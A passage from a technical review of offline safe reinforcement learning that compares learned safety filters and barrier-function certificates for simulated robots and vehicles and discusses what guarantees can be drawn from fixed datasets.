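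A second test, with a boat in a river current, shows that a policy with a filter can be little safer than one without. Cloning with V-OCBF was safe in 97.6% of episodes, but cloning with the filter of Robey and colleagues was safe in only 88.4%, about the same as COptiDICE without a filter (87.9%). FISOR was safe in 85.8% and the constrained decision transformer in 69.9%. The results do not include cloning without a filter, so they don't show how much either filter improved safety.

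### Errors in the dynamics model

The true dynamics are known in the vehicle test, so Tayal and colleagues could measure how much less safe the filter is when it uses a learned model instead. They also tried two worse models, one trained for half the usual number of steps and the other for a quarter.

| Dynamics in the filter | Mean prediction error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 99.5% |
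| Learned | 0.015 | 98.3% |
| Learned, half the training | 0.029 | 97.0% |
| Learned, a quarter of the training | 0.045 | 96.3% |

The failure rate was 1.7% with the learned model and 0.5% with the true dynamics, so the learned model accounts for roughly 1.2 percentage points. The remaining failures could come from errors in the barrier function, from the finite time steps, or from starting positions where a collision was already unavoidable. Tripling the model's error about doubled the failure rate, but V-OCBF was still slightly safer than FISOR even with the worst model.

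Using the learned model to train the barrier function as well, which V-OCBF avoids, did more damage. It reduced safe episodes to 94.6% and reward from 54.9 to 46.4.

In this test, the dynamics model added failures in about one episode in 80, which weakens the objection that run-time filters introduce a new source of failure by relying on such a model. But the vehicle has only three state variables and moves smoothly. A walking robot is much harder to model because its feet keep hitting the ground, and repeating the test on one would require its true dynamics.

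### MoViL on the benchmark

Wang and Zhang evaluated MoViL on 17 DSRL tasks with a cost budget of 10, using three training runs and 20 episodes per run. The table shows average normalised reward and cost. A normalised cost of at most 1 is within budget.

| Method | Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.73 / 1.41 | 0.44 / 1.18 | 6 of 17 |
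| FISOR | 0.43 / 0.17 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 16 of 17 |
| MoViL | 0.56 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.03 | 17 of 17 |

MoViL earned more reward than FISOR at a lower average cost in both simulators. The transformer earned the most reward in Bullet Safety Gym, but it exceeded the budget on six of the eight tasks there. FISOR is a strong baseline for cost, since Chemingui and colleagues call it the state of the art for strict cost limits, but it is a weaker baseline for reward. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) also found FISOR conservative on DSRL and attributed this to its hard constraints.

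The averages don't show how cost differs between tasks. In Bullet Safety Gym, FISOR's cost rounds to 0.00 on six of the eight tasks, and MoViL's on three. FISOR's average is higher because it used 76% and 57% of the budget on the other two. A user who wants almost no violations on as many tasks as possible would therefore prefer FISOR there. MoViL does better by this measure in MetaDrive, where its cost rounds to 0.00 on two tasks and FISOR's on none.

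MoViL's worst result was a normalized cost of 0.11, on a task where a car drives in a circle. With a budget of 10 per episode, that is a total cost of about 66 over 60 episodes. MoViL therefore met the budget on this task but missed its goal of zero violations.

### How much the check contributes

To find out what MoViL's run-time check adds, Wang and Zhang compared three versions on the eight Bullet tasks. Imitation alone earned more reward than the full method, but its cost came close to the budget of 10, while the full method's cost averaged about 0.4. Most of MoViL's cost advantage therefore comes from the check and the fallback, and very little from the policy.

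Another version always takes the action with the lowest predicted cost among the ten candidates. This reduced cost compared with imitation alone, but the full method, which intervenes only when the proposed action fails the check, had an even lower cost and much more reward. A likely reason is that the lowest of ten predictions is often an underestimate, just as the highest of several reward estimates is often too high. Taking the action with the lowest predicted cost at every step also moves the robot further from the behaviour in the data.

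The quality of the learned viable set made some difference. Average cost rose when Wang and Zhang left out the correction of the probabilities, and rose further when they no longer protected recorded states that were followed by safe steps. But training the check on a quarter of the data, with the imitating policy and the cost prediction unchanged, gave similar results on three tasks. These three versions do not show how well a much simpler check would do, such as one that intervenes whenever the predicted cost exceeds a threshold, because all three use the viable set to decide when to intervene.

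### The missing combinations

Neither paper adds its filter to FISOR, so the vehicle test covers only three of the four combinations of policy and filter needed to separate the policy's contribution from the filter's.

| Policy | No added filter | V-OCBF filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| FISOR | 95.8% | Not tested |

V-OCBF's filter let through about 3.4% of the cloned policy's failures. If it let through the same share of FISOR's failures, the combination would fail in one episode in 700. However, both methods learn a safety value from the same records and could be wrong about the same states. The filter would then miss most of FISOR's failures. It might also make FISOR less safe by pushing it into states that FISOR's policy handles badly. The published results don't rule out any of these outcomes.

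The existing comparisons have other weaknesses. Tayal and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, using official implementations for most of them, but researchers usually know best how to tune their own method. On the tasks with a speed limit, V-OCBF learns from a safety margin that measures how close the robot is to the limit, while cost-constrained methods learn from a recorded cost of 0 or 1. This more informative signal may explain part of V-OCBF's advantage on those tasks. All the tests were in simulation, so they leave out the sensor faults and delays of a real robot.

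A better design would test each policy with each filter and with no filter. The policies could be cloning, the constrained decision transformer, FISOR with and without its final selection, and MoViL's imitation policy. The filters could be V-OCBF, MoViL's check and one older barrier function. All of them would use the same fixed dataset and safety margin, and every combination would start from the same states. Useful measurements would be the share of episodes without violations, the reward, and how often the filter changed the action.

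This gives 20 combinations but requires little extra training, since the policies and filters can be trained separately. A single ranking of complete controllers would still help someone who wants to deploy one unchanged. The full grid would also show whether to improve the policy or the filter next.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) already uses parts of this design. It tests robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, each with and without a filter that looks ahead in an exact simulator. The filter raised safety for all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination, with 210 pairs of episodes, it made 55 unsafe episodes safe and one safe episode unsafe. A comparison of averages would have shown only the net gain of 54 safe episodes. An offline learner has no exact simulator, however, so its filter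 would probably do worse.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tests a filter for drones with unreliable satellite positioning. The researchers used a policy without robustness training so that any gain in safety would come from the filter. They propose testing the same filter with a robustly trained policy next, and expect the two protections to complement each other.

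The column without a filter is needed because a filter can reduce safety. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), a filter trained offline and then kept fixed lowered the share of safe trajectories from 57.8% to 18.2% on one task and from 45.5% to 27.3% on another. A version that kept learning during operation, which makes it online rather than offline learning, raised the share on the first task to 80.2%. These results contradict the general claim that a filter learned offline can safely be added to any policy.

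### Policies that work against their filter

A policy trained without a safety filter does not learn what happens after the filter corrects its actions. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a barrier filter often pushed robots with imitation-trained policies into states unlike the training data, and the policies had difficulty recovering. The paper's own filter slows the robot down but keeps it on its planned path, and its task success rate was 51% higher in simulation. Two filters that classify the same actions as unsafe can therefore differ in task success because they correct those actions differently.

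Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, measured this effect in a simulated game between two four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of the field, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second game, one robot attacks and the other defends. The researchers trained four kinds of policy without a filter, then tested each with and without the same learned filter. Their own method, S2C, trains the policy with the filter in place and keeps the filter afterwards. The table gives the percentage of safe episodes, followed by the percentage of wins.

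| Training method | Symmetric game, no filter | Symmetric game, filter | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 84 / 56 | 88 / 51 | 70 / 68 | 69 / 46 |
| Penalty for violations | 76 / 53 | 89 / 54 | 69 / 51 | 77 / 42 |
| Budget, limited policy updates | 65 / 38 | 84 / 41 | 47 / 22 | 71 / 31 |
| Budget, Lagrange multiplier | 69 / 37 | 92 / 45 | 68 / 63 | 76 / 50 |
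| S2C | – | 90 / 77 | – | 88 / 78 |

In the symmetric game, the filter made all four policies safer without changing their win rates much. In the game of attack and defence, it lowered the win rates of three policies by 10 to 22 percentage points, and one of these three became no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter interrupts them repeatedly. S2C had learned tactics that seldom needed correction, and it won far more often with similar or better safety.

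Both the filter and the policies learned by trial and error in thousands of parallel simulations, so none of this training was offline. The table has no results for S2C without its filter, so it does not show how safe S2C's policy is by itself.

### Training with the filter in place

Training with the filter would help the robot from the previous section that waits forever in front of a narrow passage. It would find that the filter always stops it there and learn to take the detour. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter need not reduce the policy's eventual performance, provided the filter is permissive enough and stays in place after training.

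*FAITH* (2026) trains a filter and a policy together. When the policy no longer learned with the filter in place, reward fell and safety declined slightly, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions. A new policy trained with the finished filter held fixed did about as well as the original. A good filter can therefore be useful for policies other than the one it was developed with, which is a reason to score filters separately.

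But a policy trained this way may come to depend on its filter. When the vehicle from the first section is 3 metres from the wall, the filter limits its speed to 1 metre per second. Proposals of 1, 2 and 5 metres per second all lead to the same speed and reward, so training does not discourage the policy from proposing 5. If it did propose 5 and someone had removed the filter, the vehicle would drive at the wall at 5 metres per second.

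Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained teams of three simulated robots with a barrier filter that used known dynamics. They then tested the policies without the filter, both in the original setting and in teams of 16.

| Training behind the filter | Episodes with collisions, 3 robots | Episodes with collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
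| Standard method, learns from proposed actions | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning from corrected actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning plus imitation of the filter | 0% | 7.0% |
| Imitation of the filter only | 0% | 2.0% |

The standard method learned almost no safe behavior of its own. Kostrikov and colleagues' implicit Q-learning did much better with three robots because it learned from the actions the robots actually carried out. It still failed with larger teams because the filter had kept near-collisions out of the training data. For the last two rows, the researchers generated artificial near-collision states, computed the filter's output for each, and trained the policy to imitate it.

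These results point to a difficulty in copying a filtered controller into an ordinary network. A copy trained only on recorded states may fail as soon as a small error takes it to a state outside the recordings. Adding artificial states to the training data would help, but only if the filter's outputs there are correct. Gadipudi and colleagues could rely on known dynamics, but a filter learned from a fixed dataset would have to extrapolate in the states where the copy most depends on it.

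The robots also train online, collecting new experience while the filter is active. *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) first trains a driving policy offline, then improves it online while a barrier filter checks its actions.

An offline learner can imitate part of this process by discarding recorded actions that the filter would reject and learning only from the rest. FISOR comes close, since it excludes actions that lead out of the learned viable set when training its policy. However, it still learns its reward values from all the recorded transitions, so it may assign a high value to the narrow passage because some recorded robot drove through it unsafely. CPQ avoids this by updating its reward values only from transitions it classifies as safe. A policy trained with both rules would be useful to add to the grid of policies and filters, because its offline training would already account for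 the filter's corrections.

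## What a certificate learned from fixed data can guarantee

A barrier function guarantees safety only if its condition holds at every state in the safe set. Training only reduces the average error at recorded states, so a trained network is only a candidate certificate. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that V-OCBF's barrier is "not a formally verified certificate" and that its guarantees remain empirical. They prove only that the controller keeps the system in the safe set for one more step, and only if the barrier B and its Lie derivatives are exact.

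A computer can evaluate the network B and its slope at any state, recorded or not. Establishing how the system moves from an unrecorded state is much harder, because the data don't show it.

If the dynamics are known, computation alone can establish that a candidate is a certificate. If the left side of the barrier condition, under the best allowed input, is at least 0.1 at every point of a grid and changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, it cannot be negative within 0.025 of any grid point. If distance means the largest change in any one variable, a grid with a spacing of 0.05 in each variable then covers every state in between. When each variable has a range of 1, this grid needs about 400 points for two variables and 64 million for six. Tayal and colleagues mention this kind of check as future work.

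### How the implication breaks

A small error in B can come with a large error in its slope, and the filter uses the slope. For the vehicle that sets its speed directly, the correct function is B = d − 1. A network might instead learn d − 1 + 0.01 sin(100d), which is never wrong by more than a centimetre. But its slope varies between 0 and 2 instead of staying at 1. Where the slope is 0, the speed drops out of the barrier condition, and the filter allows any speed. FISOR and MoViL avoid this particular problem because they compare values, not slopes.

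Errors in the learned dynamics also distort the condition. If the predicted rate of change of B is never wrong by more than 0.2, requiring the left side to be at least 0.2 instead of 0 makes up for the error, provided some allowed input can meet the stricter condition. But the 0.2 bound must hold at every state the system can reach, and a test on held-out records only gives the typical error at states like the recorded ones.

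Wang and Zhang judge safety only at the sampled states, so violations between time steps can go undetected. Their Dubins car moves 0.1 units per step. On a straight path, it could cut about 0.0016 units into the round obstacle between two states that both count as safe. That overlap hardly matters, but the same car could drive through a wall less than 0.1 units thick without registering a violation.

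Limits on the input can leave the quadratic program without a solution. If this happens inside the safe set and the dynamics model is correct, B is not a barrier function. V-OCBF's slack variable does not restore the guarantee.

The filter also changes which states the system visits. If the reference controller keeps proposing unsafe actions, the filter holds the system at the edge of the safe set, which the behaviour policy may rarely have visited. B is close to zero there, so a small error in B can cause an unsafe state to be classified as safe. The error rate during operation can therefore be higher than that measured on recorded states.

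### Measuring a candidate

Tan and colleagues propose two measures of how good a candidate barrier function is. Validity is the share of states where the candidate meets the requirements of a barrier function. The candidate must be negative in every unsafe state, and wherever it is not negative, some action must keep it from falling by more than 10% in one step. Coverage is the share of states the candidate classifies as safe. A function that is negative everywhere has perfect validity and zero coverage, so neither measure is useful alone.

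In the pole-balancing experiments, validity tended to rise during training as coverage fell. Two types of network produced policies with almost the same average return, 493 and 500, but the first had a validity of 0.48 and a coverage of 0.77, while the second had 0.75 and 0.48. Even a validity of 0.999 would not make a candidate a certificate, because the system may pass through one of the remaining states.

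Measuring validity normally requires trying every action at each sampled state, which takes a simulator or known dynamics. A fixed dataset can still confirm at some states the second requirement, that some action keeps B high enough. If the system is deterministic and the recorded action kept B high enough, the state meets the requirement. If the recorded action did not, the result is inconclusive because another action might have. Checking that B is negative in unsafe states is easier because it requires only a list of those states.

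Tan and colleagues also prove that a value function can be somewhat wrong and still give a valid barrier function. With γ = 0.99, if every doomed state fails within ten steps, their theorem allows errors of up to about 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. However, a finite sample cannot establish that a value function meets this limit, because the limit applies to the largest error at any state.

### MoViL's recovery theorem

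Wang and Zhang's theorem about MoViL's learned sets starts from deterministic transitions. It also assumes that the estimated probabilities in each layer are too high by at most ε₊ and too low by at most ε₋. Finally, it considers a set C of safe states in which the behaviour policy always has a probability of at least α of choosing an action that stays in C. If the threshold p_min for keeping a state satisfies

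ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

then the learned set after k layers contains all of C and no state from which failure within k steps is unavoidable.

The proof is short. If no action leads from a state into the previous set, the true probability is 0, the estimate is at most ε₊, and the state is removed. At a state in C, the true probability is at least α, so the estimate is at least α − ε₋ and the state remains.

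Excluding doomed states therefore does not depend on α. The minimum share of safe recorded actions matters only for keeping viable states. With MoViL's threshold of 0.1 and ε₋ = 0.05, at least 15% of the behaviour policy's actions must be safe at each state in C. If only hard braking avoids a collision and the recorded drivers braked hard 5% of the time, MoViL may exclude the state even though it is viable. This restricts where the car can go but does not make it less safe.

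Deterministic transitions matter more for safety because, if outcomes are random, an unsafe state can stay in the set when its recorded outcome happens to be safe. More data of the same kind may not solve this, because a dataset with one recorded next state per transition cannot show the worst state the same action might have led to. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on a related offline method, acknowledges this limitation.

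The limit on overestimates must hold at every state in the previous set, including states missing from the data. MoViL accepted 0.42% of the unsafe states in the Dubins-car test, even though transitions were deterministic. The theorem covers the nested sets under accurate estimates, but the test used only the last trained network, so this result does not contradict the theorem. The theorem also does not cover the final controller, whose fallback may choose an action that fails the safety check.

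### Calibrating the threshold

Conformal prediction does not require the network to be accurate everywhere. It measures errors on held-out cases and adds a correction large enough to cover most of them. For example, an engineer might have 99 calibration states for which both the learned safety value and the true one are known. Each state's score is the amount by which the learned value overstates its safety. The engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and, for an error rate of 5%, takes the one with rank

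⌈(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05)⌉ = 95.

The correction subtracts this 95th score from every learned value. A new state drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its score exceeds the 95th with probability at most 5%. With fewer than 19 calibration states, the required rank would exceed the number of scores, and no correction would be large enough.

This argument works for any network and any dynamics, but the calibration states and the new state must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 99 states, the true error rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points.

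*Safe Flow Q-Learning* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) presents a related method, SafeFQL, that also accounts for this variation. It learns a safety value and a policy from a fixed dataset. In the sign convention used here, a state initially counts as safe if its value is above zero. Calibration then checks for states that pass this test but from which the learned policy fails, and raises the threshold until few enough of them remain. In the six tasks tested, the threshold rose to 0.07 for Hopper and 0.04 for Walker2D, and stayed at zero for the other four.

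SafeFQL discounts the safety margin itself, as the method of El-Hajj and colleagues does, so states from which the system can stay safe forever have an exact value of zero, which is the threshold. The trained values therefore need some correction.

The guarantee comes from counting how often the policy fails from random states in the accepted set. The table shows how many states to sample for 95% confidence that the unsafe share of the set is below a given limit.

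| Limit on the unsafe share | Sample with no failures | Sample with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The theorem appears in a supplement that may not have been peer reviewed. Its printed conclusion is only that the learned value is safe throughout the accepted set, which is true by construction. The proof establishes the useful result, about the policy's actual safety, one step earlier. The theorem also covers a single threshold chosen in advance, while the algorithm tries several. With 20 thresholds, dividing the 5% risk of error equally among them would fix this, but the sample needed for a 1% limit would grow from 299 to about 600.

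A more serious problem is finding out whether the new policy fails from a given state. Recorded trajectories show only what happened under the behaviour policy. Tayal and colleagues describe SafeFQL's calibration data as held out, but they do not explain how to get the new policy's results without running it. Simulator runs would provide them, but an engineer with only a fixed dataset has no simulator. An estimate from the same records could repeat the errors that the calibration is supposed to correct.

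The starting states also matter, because a sample spread across the accepted set poorly represents a robot that always starts in the same doorway. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) estimates the uncertainty of a barrier condition while the system learns online, so its estimates can follow the states the system visits. An offline learner cannot adapt its estimates this way because its data are fixed.

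### Growing a set and certifying it

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, certify a property of the system instead of the results of one policy. They look for a set of safe states where, from each state, some policy keeps the system in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume that the probability of each outcome is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with only the weights unknown.

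The method works backwards from step N. At each stage, it uses least squares to estimate the probability of staying in the set, then subtracts a margin to get a lower bound. The margin is larger for state-action pairs unlike those in the data. The method then removes every state whose lower bound is less than 1 − ε and repeats the calculation with the smaller set until there are no more states to remove.

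The resulting set is still a candidate because the search used the data to choose it and may have kept states that look safe only by chance. The lower bounds hold with a chosen confidence η for a set fixed in advance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore grow the set on one dataset and certify it only if all its states pass a single evaluation on a second dataset. A set that lacks the required property passes with probability at most 1 − η. With η = 0.95, someone who tested 100 such sets, each on fresh data, could still expect to accept up to five.

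The two datasets must be independent. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend collecting them in separate episodes, with fresh starts and a fixed policy. They rule out splitting a single replay buffer afterwards, because a learner's later actions depend on its earlier data. Collecting new episodes this way would be interaction with the system, even if they were used only to test the set.

An engineer with only a fixed dataset could hold out whole trajectories before training starts. This works if the episodes are independent, as the records of different patients might be. It works less well for the DSRL datasets, which were thinned out in crowded regions, so whether one trajectory was kept depends on the others. The theory also requires a separate dataset for each of the N stages, which uses up a fixed dataset quickly.

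The certification data can come from any controller that tries the relevant actions, because the property concerns what the system does after each action. The engineer never has to run the new policy, whereas SafeFQL's calibration seems to require running it. But the features must be right. If they omit the road surface, for example, evaluation on the second dataset has the same omission and may not reveal the mistake.

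Hashimoto and colleagues tested the sets as shields for online learners, on a two-variable task in which a car must climb out of a valley. Shielding raised the number of training runs without a violation from 9 of 30 to all 30 for each of two learning algorithms. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 with the other. The experiment does not show whether reserved records would be enough to certify a useful set offline.

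### From one step to a whole run

A guarantee for a single step says little about a long run. If a safety check has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

At ten steps per second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. Reducing the chance of at least one error in those steps to 5% requires an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 58,000 independent cases without an error.

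Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they are all in one region of the state space, most runs never encounter one, while a run that enters the region may encounter many. An error also need not cause a violation, because a correct check at the next step may prevent one. So 63% is not a forecast. But if nothing is known about how the errors depend on each other, the upper bound on the chance of at least one error is the sum of the probabilities, 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%, which guarantees nothing.

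The sets of Hashimoto and colleagues do not need the independence assumption. With N = 1 and ε = 0.001, every state in the set has an action that keeps the system in the set with probability at least 0.999. The system can therefore stay inside for 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With N = 1,000, the tolerance ε would apply to the entire run, but the calculation would have 1,000 stages and subtract a margin for uncertainty at each one.

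*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) also gives a confidence level for a whole horizon. It uses a learned dynamics model and conformal error intervals to check whether the system is likely to stay safe for K steps. But it trains its policy with algorithms such as PPO, which collect new data, so the method as a whole is not offline.

### When the data contain no violations

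Methods that work backwards from violations cannot start if the data contain none, and a value function that classifies every state as safe then fits the data perfectly. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how human supervision can produce data without violations. If an operator stops a robot just before each collision, the last recorded state looks safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle.

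If the designer can list the unsafe states, a learner can sample them without visiting them. Tan and colleagues trained their value function towards zero on such samples, and in one comparison this raised validity from 0.48 to 0.60. The samples show which states are violations, but not which other states inevitably lead to them.

The method of Xue and colleagues, PROCO, uses a written description of the constraint and a learned dynamics model:

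1. A language model reads descriptions of the task and the constraint, and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the constraint.
2. The program tests this function on the data. The function must flag every recorded violation, if there are any, and the share of safe recorded states that it flags must lie within a preset range. Otherwise, the language model receives feedback and tries again.
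3. Several dynamics models learn from the recorded transitions.
4. The current policy runs inside these models from recorded states, with random noise added to its actions. The program keeps the simulated trajectories that contain a violation.
5. A safety value learns from the recorded and simulated transitions together. For simulated transitions, it uses the worst next state that any of the models predicts.

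For the braking vehicle, the description might require a distance of at least 1 metre, and the generated function might flag anything below 1.5 metres. The stricter limit puts violations closer to the recorded states, so the models' errors accumulate over fewer steps. Xue and colleagues prove a bound that shows the benefit. With γ = 0.99 and constraint values of −1 for safe and 1 for unsafe states, the bound guarantees that a doomed state can be identified ten steps before a violation if the model's error term is below about 0.09. Five steps before a violation, the error term can be as large as 0.19.

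A certificate learned this way depends on the written description and on the function generated from it. If there are no recorded violations, any function meets the requirement to flag all of them. The second test can detect a function that flags far too many or too few safe states, but not one that omits a hazard. A function that accounts for walls and ignores a staircase could pass both tests. But an engineer can read and correct the function, so this weakness is no worse than with the hand-written safety margins that V-OCBF uses.

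The dynamics models are harder to check. PROCO's simplest theorem assumes that the models' predictions always include the true next state, which Xue and colleagues admit is rarely the case. Without recorded violations, the models have to extrapolate where accuracy matters most. For example, if no recorded driver braked on ice, the models may all predict the same wrong stopping distance. Xue and colleagues report average safety improvements of over 400% in simulated tasks using datasets with only safe records, but these results don't test whether the models' predictions would include the true next state on a new system.

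### Guarantees without any interaction

A fixed dataset alone cannot rule out an unrecorded danger. Two systems can produce the same data and differ only in the effect of one untried action, which is harmless in one system and fatal in the other. A method needs knowledge from outside the data to guarantee that this action is safe.

With known dynamics, an engineer can verify B at every state by computation. The dataset then affects how large the safe set is, but not whether the proof is correct. If only the right features or the possible transitions are known, recorded data can still support a guarantee that holds with high probability. The interval-model shield is an example for small systems. MoViL's theorem also remains true without interaction, but it assumes a limit on estimation errors that cannot be checked from the recorded data.

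Guarantees about how often a particular controller fails are harder to keep. In principle, an engineer could reweight recorded trajectories to estimate the controller's cost, as high-confidence policy improvement does. But a barrier filter returns one exact action, and when actions are continuous, almost no recorded action matches it exactly, so nearly every trajectory would get a weight of zero.

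Even a correct proof applies only while the system behaves as it did when the data were recorded. The certificate d − 1 − v²/4 assumes that the brakes can slow the vehicle at 2 metres per second squared. On a wet road that allows only half that deceleration, a vehicle at 4 metres per second needs 8 metres to stop instead of 4, so it could hit the wall from a state that the certificate classifies as safe.
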